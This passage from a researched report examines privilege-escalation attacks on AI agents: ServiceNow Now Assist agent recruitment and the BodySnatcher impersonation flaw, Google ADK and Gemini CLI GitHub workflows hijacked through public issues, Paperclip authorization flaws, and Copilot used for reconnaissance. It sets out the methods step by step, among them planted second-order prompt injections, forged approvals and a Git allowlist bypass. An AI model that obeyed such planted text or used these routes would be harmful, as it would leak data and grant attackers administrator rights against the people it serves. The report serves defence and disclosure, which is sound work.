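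GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026) describes another flaw in Paperclip, which let a newly registered user create an access token for any agent in any company. Paperclip checked that the user had board access but not that the user belonged to the agent's company. It then tied the token to the agent's company, so the token passed every later check of company membership. The entry describes this as the same kind of mistake as the import flaw, in code that an earlier patch had not covered.

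Layani traced other gaps to how Paperclip handled requests from people who had not signed in. Paperclip marked these requests as having no identity but passed them on, leaving each part of the program to refuse them. Some parts did not, so strangers could read instructions written for agents and details of how an installation was set up.

Paperclip's local mode, for developers working on their own machines, treated every request that arrived through the machine's internal address as coming from the administrator. This was a trust relationship, in which one system accepts another's identity or messages without checking who caused them. A hostile web page could get the developer's browser to send requests to that address, and Paperclip accepted them as the administrator's. Paperclip's developers fixed this by checking which hostname a request was meant for.

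### Whose name the log records

When an agent uses its maker's or platform's credentials, the target system's log may not show who made the request, as with the help desk's service account. Layani warns that the system may not be able to identify which agent acted either. That warning follows from how tokens work, though Oasis has a commercial interest in the problem.

In Copilot Studio, the excess right belongs to the maker. When a subcontractor asks the Jira bot about a ticket, Jira receives the maker's credentials, so its log will probably show that the maker read the ticket. With delegated access, the log would show the subcontractor's name instead. According to a copy of a Microsoft documentation page on olinfo.it, audit logs then record the action as the user's and also note the agent's involvement.

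An investigator may still be able to identify the subcontractor from Copilot Studio's records. Pluto Security found that Copilot Studio stores transcripts of conversations, including the model's reasons for choosing each tool, about 30 minutes after a session ends. The investigator would have to match these transcripts with Jira's log, probably by time. If the agent did not require a login, the transcript may not contain a name.

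Dialogflow's logs had a different gap. They recorded who had updated a Playbook, but Google's logging service did not record the overwriting of the shared program or what the new version did. The attacker could also restore the original Code Block, so the console looked normal. Varonis calls detection "nearly impossible", yet it tells customers to search for Playbook updates by unusual users, from unusual addresses or at unusual times. That search might well find the edit that began an attack, but someone investigating why one agent had started asking customers for passwords would have had no obvious reason to check another agent's Playbook.

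On a Paperclip server, the imported agent's command ran under the server's own account. Paperclip might have kept a record of the user who imported the company, but that user could have registered with a false email address. An attacker with a token for someone else's agent could also act as that agent.

GitLab's *GHSA-p7mm-r948-4q3q* (2026) describes a more direct way to falsify Paperclip's records. When someone approved or rejected a request, Paperclip took the decision-maker's name from the message that person's software sent and didn't check it against the signed-in account. A user with access to a company could therefore record a decision as the chief executive's, including a decision to "hire" a new agent. The flaw gave the user no access to new data, and GitLab lists its severity at only 4.3 out of 10. That score seems low, because Paperclip's agents may start work once a request is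 approved, and the forged entry could be the only evidence of who approved it.

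## ServiceNow agents that recruited other agents and created administrators

Delegated access would have kept the subcontractor from reading Jira tickets through a colleague's login. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents use delegated access by default, but in 2025 a researcher got them to copy a restricted ticket to a user who wasn't authorized to read it. The agents were following text that user had written while working with an administrator's rights.

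Aaron Costello found this weakness while leading security research at AppOmni, a firm that sells protection for online business software. He later found a separate flaw, which he named BodySnatcher, that let a stranger use a ServiceNow agent to create an administrator account.

### How one agent finds another

Companies that use Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, can build their own agents or use ready-made ones. Each agent has tools for a particular kind of work. An agent that can't finish a task alone can get help from others, even if nobody has designed a workflow that connects them. AppOmni calls this agent discovery.

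Two components manage the process in the background. The ReAct engine passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. The Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent when a task needs one. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* explains that agents turn to the Orchestrator when they run into difficulties. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know that these components exist.

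One agent can call on another only if their language model supports discovery, they belong to the same team, and the second agent is discoverable. In 2025, the defaults met all three conditions. Both models that AppOmni lists supported discovery. ServiceNow automatically put agents into one team when a company deployed them to the same chat assistant, and made each agent discoverable when the company published it.

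Adding an agent to an assistant could therefore extend the abilities of every other agent in it. An administrator could easily overlook this. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* says that a discoverable agent runs "when matched with a user's utterance", which suggests that a person has to ask for it. In Costello's demonstration, the administrator never asked for the second agent.

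### A restricted ticket copied into an open one

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised IT tickets. The other could read, create and update any record that ServiceNow stores as a type of task, including tickets. He also set up an account for an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's.

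He used the ordinary account to file a ticket. In its description, he instructed any agent that read it to copy the description of a restricted ticket into the new ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. This was a second-order prompt injection, so nothing happened until an agent read the ticket while working for another user.

The administrator then used the categorising agent on the ticket. The agent read the description and followed the planted instructions. It could not edit tickets itself, so the Orchestrator found the record-management agent, which read the restricted ticket and copied its description into the attacker's ticket. The attacker, an ordinary user, could then read the restricted text by opening their own ticket.

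In other tests, Costello used more complex text to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. That is a much greater gain than one ticket, because the user can then use an administrator's rights directly. On an installation that could send email, he also got agents to email the contents of records to an outside address.

AppOmni says little about how the administrator variant worked. It describes the record-management agent in the ticket demonstration as able to change only tasks. A role assignment is not a task, so the variant probably needed another agent or a tool with wider access. AppOmni's later article on BodySnatcher says the record-management agent had a tool for creating records in any table.

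The attacks were proofs of concept in Costello's own test environment, and AppOmni does not report how often they worked. AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry in a catalogue hosted by MIT, classes the findings as risk research rather than an incident. Its compilers found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

### Why the access lists allowed it

ServiceNow protects records with access control lists, which specify the roles a user needs to read or change something. The lists stopped the ordinary user from opening the restricted ticket directly. But the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation, so ServiceNow checked those rights against the lists and allowed the agents to read and write.

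ServiceNow describes a sequence of checks on the workflow, the agent and each tool. All of them start with the roles of the user who invoked the agent, and a company can narrow those roles along the way. The checks don't use the roles of the person who wrote the ticket, so more checks of the same kind would not have helped.

The lists also treated each action separately. The administrator was entitled to read the restricted ticket and to edit the ordinary user's ticket, but nothing checked whether text from the first could be copied into the second, where someone without access to the first would see it. Siu and colleagues' condition that information may flow only where permissions allow would have ruled out the copying, but not the administrator variant, in which the harm came from a change of role rather than a leak.

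ServiceNow's *Build your agent* warns of a simpler failure, in which a tool written as a script can bypass the access lists on database tables if its developer uses the wrong function. Costello's attack worked without this mistake, while the lists were in force.

### What the injection protection did

AppOmni emphasises that ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout its tests. This protection is part of Now Assist Guardian, which monitors the language model's input and output text. A July 2025 version of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* says that Guardian detects and logs attempted attacks, and that administrators can configure it to block them as well. A later version says that Guardian only logs them by default.

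AppOmni doesn't say which mode Guardian was in. If it was only logging, the attack would have succeeded even if the filter had detected it. The tests would then show that the default protection doesn't stop an attack, but not that the filter failed to detect one.

Blocking might not have worked either. ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* describes the setting for agents as protection against harmful content in "human-agent messages". The agent received the planted text through a tool that read a ticket, and it is unclear whether ServiceNow counts that as a human-agent message. A strict filter would also have trouble at a help desk, because nearly every ticket contains a request for action. ServiceNow advises customers to study the logs before they turn on blocking.

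The same page calls Guardian "a runtime layer, not an access layer", which fairly describes its limits. Guardian looks for suspicious text and works independently of the access lists that determine who may read which ticket.

### ServiceNow's position

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that ServiceNow confirmed the behaviours were intentional design choices. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" and followed from default options.

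ServiceNow clearly intended agents to call on one another, but it can't have intended ordinary users to read tickets that its own access lists kept from them. Its answer leaves customers to prevent this by choosing safer settings. That would be more reasonable if customers had deliberately grouped the agents, but AppOmni says they often didn't realise that the agents had been grouped automatically.

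It is less clear how much of the attack depended on default settings. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the attack worked only if Now Assist was in its default setup. The discovery settings were defaults, but AppOmni also says that these attacks succeed only if the agents' tools run without asking for approval, and it doesn't say whether the tool that edited the ticket did so by default. In the BodySnatcher tests, the record-management agent's tool for creating records did ask for approval. Costello may have changed a setting for the ticket demonstration, or ServiceNow may have given the two tools different defaults.

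TechRadar also reported that ServiceNow would change only the documentation. ServiceNow later tightened one relevant control, however. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, told customers that newer versions require role masking, which limits an agent to an approved subset of its user's roles. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* acknowledges that agents otherwise inherit all of those roles, which can increase the risk of privilege escalation. It is unclear whether AppOmni's findings prompted the change.

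Role masking should help most against the administrator variant. If the approved roles for a ticket agent don't include the right to assign roles, planted text can't make the agent create an administrator, even when an administrator is using it. Copying a restricted ticket is harder to prevent, because an agent that manages tickets must be able to read and edit them. A role broad enough for that job may well cover both the restricted ticket and the attacker's. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* explains how administrators can override the masking requirement, but advises against it.

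### AppOmni's remedies

AppOmni recommends supervised execution for any tool that can read or change records or send email. In this mode, the tool waits for the user's approval before it acts. In the demonstration, this would have given the administrator a chance to refuse before the record-management agent edited the attacker's ticket.

Whether administrators would have refused depends on what the approval request showed. An administrator who has asked an agent to categorise a ticket may see nothing strange in a request to update that ticket. They would notice the attack only if they saw the new text and realised it came from somewhere else. AppOmni says supervision drastically reduces the risk, but reports no test of how often administrators catch such an attack.

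Supervision also takes time. If a help desk had to approve every ticket an agent read, it would gain little from its agents. Supervising edits and emails would be enough to stop the copying, since the attacker gains nothing when an agent merely reads a restricted ticket for an administrator. Staff could also give each approval request more attention because there would be fewer.

AppOmni also advises companies to separate their agents into teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. This would have stopped the ticket demonstration even if no one was paying attention. The Orchestrator can only choose agents from the team attached to the current channel, so it would have found none that could edit the ticket.

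Separating agents into teams offers less protection when one agent already has all the tools an attacker needs. The record-management agent could both read and edit tickets, so an attacker could probably have misused it through planted text without recruiting another agent. AppOmni acknowledges that an attack can still use any of a team's capabilities. Companies that separate agents also lose some of the convenience of discovery, which lets agents handle tasks no one planned for.

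The override setting makes tools run without approval even if they are configured to require it. According to AppOmni, it affects every agent with at least one autonomous tool. Both AppOmni and ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* say that it is off by default. Leaving it off preserves supervision where a company has already chosen it, but doesn't add supervision to tools that were already autonomous. The setting is still worth checking because turning it on can remove supervision from many tools at once.

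AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents and comparing the tools they use with the task the user gave them. It sells a product called AgentGuard that does this for ServiceNow, and Costello writes that he built it. His article gives no figures for how many attacks the product detects or false alarms it raises. AppOmni's commercial interest matters less for its other recommendations, because customers can follow them with settings ServiceNow already provides.

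Even with all of these measures, the access lists cannot detect that the instruction came from the ticket's author rather than the administrator.

### BodySnatcher and the shared secret

BodySnatcher, or CVE-2025-12420, required no planted text and no administrator to trigger it. The attacker impersonated the administrator instead.

The flaw was in the connection between ServiceNow and outside chat programs. Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, runs fixed procedures called topics, such as filing a ticket or resetting a password. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. ServiceNow accepts the chat program's messages because the program presents a secret, which works like a password. It then links the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account so that the chatbot acts for the right employee.

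According to AppOmni, when ServiceNow extended this arrangement to AI agents, it gave every customer's installation the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against other companies. ServiceNow also linked people to accounts by email address alone. Anyone who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could start a conversation as that administrator. Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication did not stop this, because the attacker never went through the normal login.

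This was a trust relationship because ServiceNow relied on the outside program to identify its user. Linking by email can be defensible if only a trusted chat program has the secret and that program has already authenticated the employee. But all customers shared the same secret, so ServiceNow could not be sure that either condition was met. Unlike the Instagram attackers, who had to receive a code in a mailbox they controlled, a BodySnatcher attacker only had to know somebody's email address.

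Costello turned the impersonation into an administrator account by using an internal topic that could start any active AI agent, provided the user had the necessary permissions. AppOmni says customers had generally believed that an agent could run only in channels where someone had enabled it. ServiceNow required an account for the interface it had designed for outside agents, but the Virtual Agent interface gave access to the same topic without one. Paperclip's import function had a similar weakness.

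Costello chose the record-management agent, which ServiceNow supplied to customers as an example. It had a tool that could create records in any table, including the tables for user accounts and their roles. Acting as the administrator, he had the agent create a new user and assign it the administrator role. He then set a password through the normal password reset process and logged in.

### Approval from an impostor

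The tool that created the records was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for approval before it created the user and again before it assigned the role. Costello never saw these requests, because ServiceNow sent its replies to an address he didn't control. But he could predict them, so he sent the approvals anyway, and ServiceNow accepted them as the administrator's.

AppOmni's advice on supervised execution still makes sense for planted text, where the real administrator receives the approval request, but it offers no protection once an attacker controls the conversation where approval is given. ServiceNow could have avoided this by sending the request somewhere that required a separate login, such as the administrator's own session on its website.

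Putting agents in separate teams would not have helped against BodySnatcher either, because Costello started the record-management agent directly instead of having another agent find it. That agent had the tool the attack needed.

### What the agent added

The shared secret and the linking by email were conventional security flaws that didn't involve a language model. AppOmni considers the risk they pose without the agent "relatively minimal". An attacker could message a company's support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to create an account, but would not receive the replies.

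That may understate the danger. Some companies use Virtual Agent topics to order hardware or reset passwords, and an impostor might have been able to start some of these procedures. AppOmni also sells security for agents, so it has an interest in emphasising the agent's role. Its main comparison is still convincing, because a topic can only do what its developer planned, while the record-management agent could turn a written request into almost any record that the impersonated user was allowed to create.

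The agent also made the one-way connection much more useful. Assigning a role required the new account's internal identifier, which ServiceNow generated and the attacker couldn't see. The agent had created the account, so it could supply the identifier. An attacker limited to fixed topics would have needed a single topic that both created an account and assigned it a role.

The attack did not add any rights that the administrator lacked. According to the official record, republished by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), an attacker could perform operations "that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". TechInformed notes that this description is more conservative than AppOmni's. If Costello had impersonated a trainee, delegated access should have limited him to the trainee's rights, so he needed an administrator's identity as well as a powerful agent.

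The agent used only one person's authority, after ServiceNow had misidentified who was asking, so it wasn't a confused deputy in quite the way Hardy's compiler was. A more cautious model might have questioned giving an administrator role to a new account with an outside email address, but like Meta's assistant, it could not have verified the user's identity.

ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That fits the record-management agent, since few tasks require an agent that can write to any table, but not the shared secret and the email linking, which were authentication failures. Giving the agent fewer privileges would have reduced the damage, but the attacker could still have impersonated people.

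### Disclosure, fixes and evidence of use

AppOmni reported BodySnatcher on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts and notified customers. It replaced the shared secret and removed the record-management agent. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own servers had to install newer versions of Now Assist AI Agents (5.1.18 or 5.2.19) and the Virtual Agent API (3.15.2 or 4.0.4).

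This fix probably also affected the ticket attack, which appears to have used the same record-management agent. Updated installations may no longer have had that agent by the time AppOmni published the demonstration in November. A company that had built a similar agent would still have been exposed.

The public learned of BodySnatcher on 12 January 2026, when ServiceNow published the CVE record. The Stack reports that ServiceNow had kept its earlier advisory on a customer portal. It describes the CVE number as belatedly allocated, but the GCVE record shows that ServiceNow had reserved the number on 28 October, so the delay was in publishing it. ServiceNow told Costello it wanted to give customers with their own servers time to install the fix.

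ServiceNow rated BodySnatcher's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.8. They used different versions of the rating scale, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect a disagreement. AppOmni called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date. The ratings can't confirm this because they measure what an attacker could do to an affected system, not how many organisations were exposed.

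Estimates of its reach are also imprecise. Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because ServiceNow gave the agent to everyone by default. But in AppOmni's technical account, the agent came with the Now Assist AI application, and the flaw affected only certain versions. AppOmni says nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use Now Assist and Virtual Agent, but it doesn't say how many customers that is or how many ran an affected version.

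ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in an entry dated 14 January 2026. But Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether someone impersonated the user, so an investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or a new administrator account with an outside email address. ServiceNow could look for these more easily on the systems it hosts than on customers' own servers.

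GCVE also displays an EPSS score, which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The score is about 53%, higher than for almost 99% of vulnerabilities. This forecast is not evidence that an attack has taken place, but it is a good reason for customers with old versions to upgrade.

AppOmni warns that companies can recreate the problem in their own integrations. It advises them to require a second proof of identity when someone links an outside account, which it says means both changing the relevant setting and having the linking script check that proof. Costello told The Stack that customers can do little about a flaw in ServiceNow's own product except keep an inventory of their agents and remove excessive powers.

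That advice would have helped against BodySnatcher. The attack could use the record-management agent as long as it was active, even if nobody at the company used it. ServiceNow's management tools can identify agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. Switching off this agent would have blocked Costello's route to an administrator account even while the shared secret still worked, unless another active agent had similar tools.

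## Google code repositories where a public issue reached a privileged agent

Costello needed an ordinary user's account at the company to plant text for a ServiceNow agent. On GitHub, which hosts code for many software projects, any outsider with an account can post text on a public project, and an AI agent may read it before a person does.

On GitHub, a repository holds a project's code. An issue is a bug report or request attached to the repository. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which takes effect when someone with sufficient rights merges it. Maintainers run the project and can make other users collaborators, who have rights that the public lacks.

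Many repositories also have workflows, which are automated procedures that start after an event such as someone opening an issue. A workflow runs on a machine called a runner and usually needs credentials. GitHub generates a token for each run, with the permissions set in the workflow. Developers can add other credentials, such as a key to a cloud service or a personal access token, which lets a program act as a particular GitHub user. Code on the runner can often read all of these credentials.

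GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that sorts issues. When someone opens an issue, the agent reads the title and text, adds a label such as "bug" or "question", and posts a comment explaining its choice. Other programs may also read these comments, so permission to label and comment may be less harmless than it sounds.

### A command from a trusted account

In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) showed how a comment of this kind could start a more powerful agent in a Google repository. He works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The repository holds the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit for building agents. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, reports that the toolkit has been downloaded more than 90 million times. The Hacker News notes that the flaw was in the repository's automation, not in the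 toolkit itself.

Lisichkin reported the two workflows on 5 June 2026, very soon after Google added them. The first ran an agent on every new issue and posted its analysis as a comment from an account called adk-bot. The second ran an agent that wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request. It started only when an owner, member or collaborator posted a particular command in a comment.

Adk-bot was a collaborator. GitHub has separate kinds of identity for programs, but the ADK team had given the bot an ordinary user account and a personal access token. An attacker could therefore open an issue with text that induced the first agent to include the command in its comment. The second workflow would check that the comment's author was a collaborator and then start. Its agent would fetch the issue, including the attacker's text, and work on it with a collaborator's token.

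The check correctly identified adk-bot as having posted the command, but it did not establish who had caused adk-bot to post it. A stranger could therefore issue commands through the trusted bot. The first agent was a confused deputy by Hardy's definition, because it used its authority to start the workflow for someone who lacked that authority. Siu and colleagues' formula gives the same result, and is easier to apply here than to the poisoned help-desk ticket, because the stranger who opened the issue also started the task.

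Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. Costello had already made ServiceNow agents recruit one another, but in a test environment. A pull request that adk-bot opened on 4 June shows that Google's workflows were live. But the published attacks were proofs of concept that the researchers controlled, so Lisichkin's claim holds only if a vulnerable production configuration counts as such a case.

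### A forged review

Three days earlier, Lisichkin had reported a similar weakness in the agents that handled pull requests. One of them could only view, label and comment on pull requests, but it commented as adk-bot. A comment addressed to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, could start a more powerful workflow if the commenter had the right status.

He tested the idea on his own imitation of Google's project. At first the model ignored the planted comment, because its instructions told it to follow the project's guidelines for contributors. It complied once he presented the comment as a step in the normal review process. The model's adherence to its instructions therefore offered some protection, but little against an attacker who can read the guidelines and try again. Another researcher had already induced the triage agent in Google's own repository to post a harmless marker phrase.

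The second agent could run commands without restriction, so Lisichkin could make it extract the token that GitHub had generated for the job. The token did not allow pushing code to the repository, but it did allow editing other people's comments, approving changes and dismissing reviews.

In his scenario for using those rights, an attacker hides malicious code in a pull request alongside a real fix and waits until a member of the project has asked a colleague to review it. The attacker then opens a second pull request that triggers the agents. To make it look as if the first pull request has been reviewed, the attacker uses the captured token to rewrite the member's comment so that it seems to request an automated review, post an approval from GitHub's automation account, and withdraw the request for a human reviewer.

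An attacker who edits a colleague's words gains nearly that colleague's authority, at least with people who trust the record. The forged approval in Paperclip had the same effect.

### What the code-fixing job held

The code-fixing job was a more valuable target because it held adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key and a credential for a Google Cloud service account. Its workflow file also declared write access to the repository's contents, but this applied only to the token that GitHub generates for each run. The job used adk-bot's personal token instead, so an intruder's access to GitHub depended on that token's permissions, known as scopes.

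Pillar demonstrated an attack that began with an issue, ran code the researchers chose on the runner and sent the bot's token to a server they controlled. The Hacker News asked Pillar what environment it had used and which credentials it had accessed, but had received no answer when it published. It is therefore not publicly known whether the captured token was Google's own or a stand-in.

The token's scopes are also unknown. Lisichkin thinks it was probably a "classic" token, an older type, possibly limited to public repositories. He found no public evidence that it could push code directly to the main branch, the version of the code that a project builds on, but in his timeline he describes it as still "broadly scoped" on 2 July. The agent was meant to work in adk-bot's copy of the repository and propose its changes through a pull request. That design makes sense for an account that cannot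 push to the main branch, but it is also a reasonable precaution for one that can, so it does not show which access the token had.

Google told Pillar that the service account had access to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI models, in a project dedicated to managing GitHub. Google did not disclose the account's other permissions. An intruder could presumably have used Google's models at Google's expense, but nothing published shows a way to get from that project into others.

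No one has identified a compromised ADK release or a real attack. Xakep reports that experts found no sign of either, while The Hacker News says only that the proofs of concept do not identify either. The Hacker News had asked Google about evidence of exploitation and was still waiting for a reply. Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's attempts to inject text across the repository. Some of those people may have been researchers like him.

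The supposedly low-privileged workflow had nearly the same access as the privileged one. According to The Hacker News, it used the same cloud credential and gave its agent the same bot token and API key. Both workflows also ran their agents through the same script. If the first agent had the same tools, an attacker might have captured the credentials there without the command that started the second. The collaborator check limited who could request a code fix, but it did little to keep strangers' text from reaching an agent with the credentials. On this reading, Pillar's account gives too much weight to the second agent and too little to Google's decision to put the same credentials in both jobs.

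### Two permitted programs

Google had tried to limit which commands the code-fixing agent could run. A check rejected commands containing special characters, such as those that join commands. It then allowed only commands that began with the name of either Git, which tracks versions of code, or GitHub's command-line tool.

Git can start other programs. Developers use this to run tests automatically before they save a change, for example, and they can tell Git where to find the program to run. The check inspected the agent's commands but not the files it wrote, so the agent could write a program to a file and then run it with a permitted Git command. Lisichkin also found a way to make Git run code without preparing a file first.

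When an allowlist restricts an agent only by program name, adding a program also allows everything that program can start, and the list doesn't show how much that is. In these repositories, the arguments to a permitted command could let the agent run anything, whereas in the simulated smart home a wrong argument to a permitted tool let in one stranger.

Google could not have removed the agent's ability to write files, because its job was to write code. Google could have confined the agent to certain directories or allowed only a few exact Git operations. But both permitted programs ran with adk-bot's token, so even with a perfect filter of this kind, an agent following an attacker's instructions could have used them to make any changes on GitHub that the token's scopes allowed, in the bot's name.

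In his advice to companies, Lisichkin writes that the difference between unrestricted tools and a tight allowlist was decisive. This fits the pull-request attack, which depended on an agent with unrestricted commands, but it fits the code-fixing agent less well, because that agent's allowlist looked tight.

### Google's response

Google deleted both workflows and a third that analysed pull requests. The patch is dated 9 June, four days after the second report, and according to its description, the workflows handled untrusted text with broad repository credentials. The Hacker News found none of the three in the repository's current version on 4 August.

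Google declined to pay a reward for the pull-request attack, though it credited Lisichkin on its Honorable Mentions page and made the repository harder to attack. Its panel reasoned that an attacker could use the captured token to tamper with a pull request, but a maintainer still had to merge it. Google does not pay for software supply chain attacks that rely on deceiving people (social engineering). For the code-fixing attack, Google said that code must also pass an internal import and review before it enters the codebase. It had not made a final decision on a reward for that report when Lisichkin published.

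The need for a human merge protected the people who install ADK. Lisichkin credits Google's safeguards, such as required human review, with preventing his findings from compromising the repository. A maintainer who reads the proposed code may still notice the malicious part, whatever the comments say. The forged record is meant to persuade that maintainer that someone has already reviewed the code. It is unknown how well this would work, because Lisichkin staged the exchange in his own project and did not test it on unsuspecting reviewers.

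Google's argument is weaker for the code-fixing attack. A stranger who captures adk-bot's token has already gained a collaborator's credential, even if Google rejects every pull request from the bot. The internal import protects Google's codebase but not the bot's account or the cloud project. Google was judging whether malicious code could reach ADK's users, but privilege escalation is a narrower test, and the attack met it as soon as the token left the runner.

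A merge rule also protects a project only from people whose tokens cannot bypass it. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) had described an attack in May on the Gemini CLI repository that also began with a public issue. SecurityWeek reports that the triage agent ran in a mode that approved all its tool calls automatically. According to Pillar, an attacker could use the first credentials to obtain a token with full write access, then push code straight to the main branch. An attacker with such a token would not have needed to deceive a maintainer. Google's defence therefore depends heavily on the scopes of adk-bot's token, which are unknown.

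RBC-Ukraine's *Експерти б'ють на сполох*, which relays a report by The Register, reports Pillar's view that isolating the agents' environments is no longer enough and that each agent should have its own narrowly limited identity. This is compatible with Google's point about merging, but it addresses how the command got through. If adk-bot had lacked collaborator status, the second workflow would have ignored its comment. Google has since announced dedicated identities for agents in its office and cloud products, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026).

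Pillar also recommends starting a privileged agent only on a signal that untrusted text cannot produce. A maintainer's click on a separate page would qualify, but a phrase in a comment would not if an agent with the right status can be manipulated into writing it.

But neither measure would have made the code-fixing agent safe. A real maintainer could legitimately have asked it to fix a stranger's issue, and the agent would then have read the stranger's text with the same credentials. The attacker would only have needed to file a believable bug report and wait for a maintainer to do this, much as Costello's attack relied on an administrator opening the planted ticket. Deleting the workflow also removed this risk, but it ended the automation.

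### Editor rights from Google's own setup

Two weeks after the ADK report, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* described another attack on the Gemini CLI repository. It also began with a public issue and led to command execution on a runner. The researchers found a plain-text credential file on the runner and used it to log in to Google Cloud as the workflow's service account. That account could impersonate other service accounts, and the researchers used them to obtain Editor rights, which allow wide changes to a cloud project.

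The workflow used a method intended to make credentials safer. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* explains that GitHub can give a workflow a token that identifies the workflow and its repository. Google Cloud accepts the token as proof of identity, so developers do not have to store and protect a permanent key. Google's tutorial *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* notes that developers using this method store only variables, which are "inherently less sensitive" than secrets.

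That is true of what remains in the repository's settings. But while the job is running, the runner has working access to the cloud, and an agent on that machine may be able to use it. Google Cloud can verify that a request comes from the right workflow, but like the collaborator check in the ADK repository, it does not verify the person whose text is directing the agent.

The two attacks escalated privileges at different points. In the ADK attack that Pillar describes, a stranger's text had to pass from one agent to another, and adk-bot's collaborator status let it through. In the run-gemini-cli attack, which needed no second agent, the escalation took place inside Google Cloud because the account behind the public workflow already had permission to impersonate more powerful accounts. Removing adk-bot's collaborator status would have closed the gap in the ADK repository, but the Gemini CLI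 project needed a narrower permission for its service account.

Spectral's *Ensure permissions to impersonate a service account are not granted*, a general guide to cloud settings, explains that the right to impersonate service accounts, when granted across a whole project, in effect gives the holder the permissions of every service account in that project. An inspection of only the triage account's direct rights would therefore have missed most of what it could do.

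Google told Pillar that the affected project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage automation. This greatly reduces the harm an intruder could have done there. But the dangerous permission came from run-gemini-cli, Google's official action (a reusable component for workflows) for running the agent on GitHub. In its tutorial, Google tells readers to copy the action's setup script and run it on their own cloud project. A company that did so in a project with customer data might have exposed far more than Google did. Pillar does not say how many projects had the permission.

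Google has since fixed the flaw, but neither correcting the script nor switching tools by itself withdraws a permission that an older version of the script granted. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google was replacing Gemini CLI with a new product, Antigravity CLI. The permission belongs to the cloud project, so it may remain after a company stops using the agent that needed it.

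SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security demonstrated attacks through issues on coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google. In a workflow that used OpenAI's Codex to find duplicate issues, an attacker could make one agent leave a malicious file, and the next agent would take its instructions from that file instead of a comment. The vendors have issued fixes. Novee counted similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, but that figure does not show how many of them give the agent credentials as powerful as those in Google's.

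## Agents used for reconnaissance in SharePoint, the Nx attack and the GTG-1002 campaign

Pillar's researchers had to find a credential file on the Gemini CLI runner before they could log in to Google Cloud from it. Security specialists call this kind of search reconnaissance, which means finding out which files, accounts, secrets, tools and permissions exist before or while exploiting them. An intruder who can use an agent may leave much of the search to it, because companies often connect agents to their documents to help employees find things quickly.

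A password or access key may give an intruder immediate access to another system. A page about how a department works can reveal its server names, and an old security report may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. Emails and calendars show who deals with whom, which helps an intruder impersonate someone. A list of the agent's tools and permissions shows what else the intruder could get the agent to do.

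A keyword search finds a document only if the intruder guesses words it contains, such as the internal name of a project. An agent that searches by meaning can work from a description and find documents that use different words. It can also explain the company's acronyms and pick out the relevant lines from many files.

Delegated access does not prevent this, because the agent only reads what the account is allowed to read. Employees can often open many more files than they know about, and a company may not notice until somebody checks. Under Siu and colleagues' formula, reading such a file through an agent is not escalation, because the user is already allowed to read it. Escalation follows if the file contains a password for a system the user has no right to enter.

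### Copilot at work for an intruder

After building HackerBot to show how Copilot Studio shared its makers' access, Michael Bargury studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, in 2024. The slides for his talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024), list Outlook, Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint, the calendar and web search as sources the assistant could use.

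Bargury also released LOLCopilot, a tool for security testers, according to Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) describes how the tool could use Copilot to get into internal emails, draft new ones in their author's style and send them in bulk.

Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists further demonstrations by Tamir Ishay Sharbat. In one, Copilot searched for sensitive data, analysed it and leaked it through Bing. In another, it gave altered bank details while citing the original files, which made the answer look trustworthy. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which had a commercial interest in the subject, and the demonstrations are too old to show what Copilot would do today.

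A year later, Pen Test Partners, a British firm that companies hire to break into their systems, described using SharePoint's agents on real assignments. Microsoft supplies a ready-made agent for each SharePoint site when a company buys Copilot licences, and some clients did not realise they had these agents. *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) reports that the agents helped the firm's team find passwords, old security test reports, explanations of internal systems and server names.

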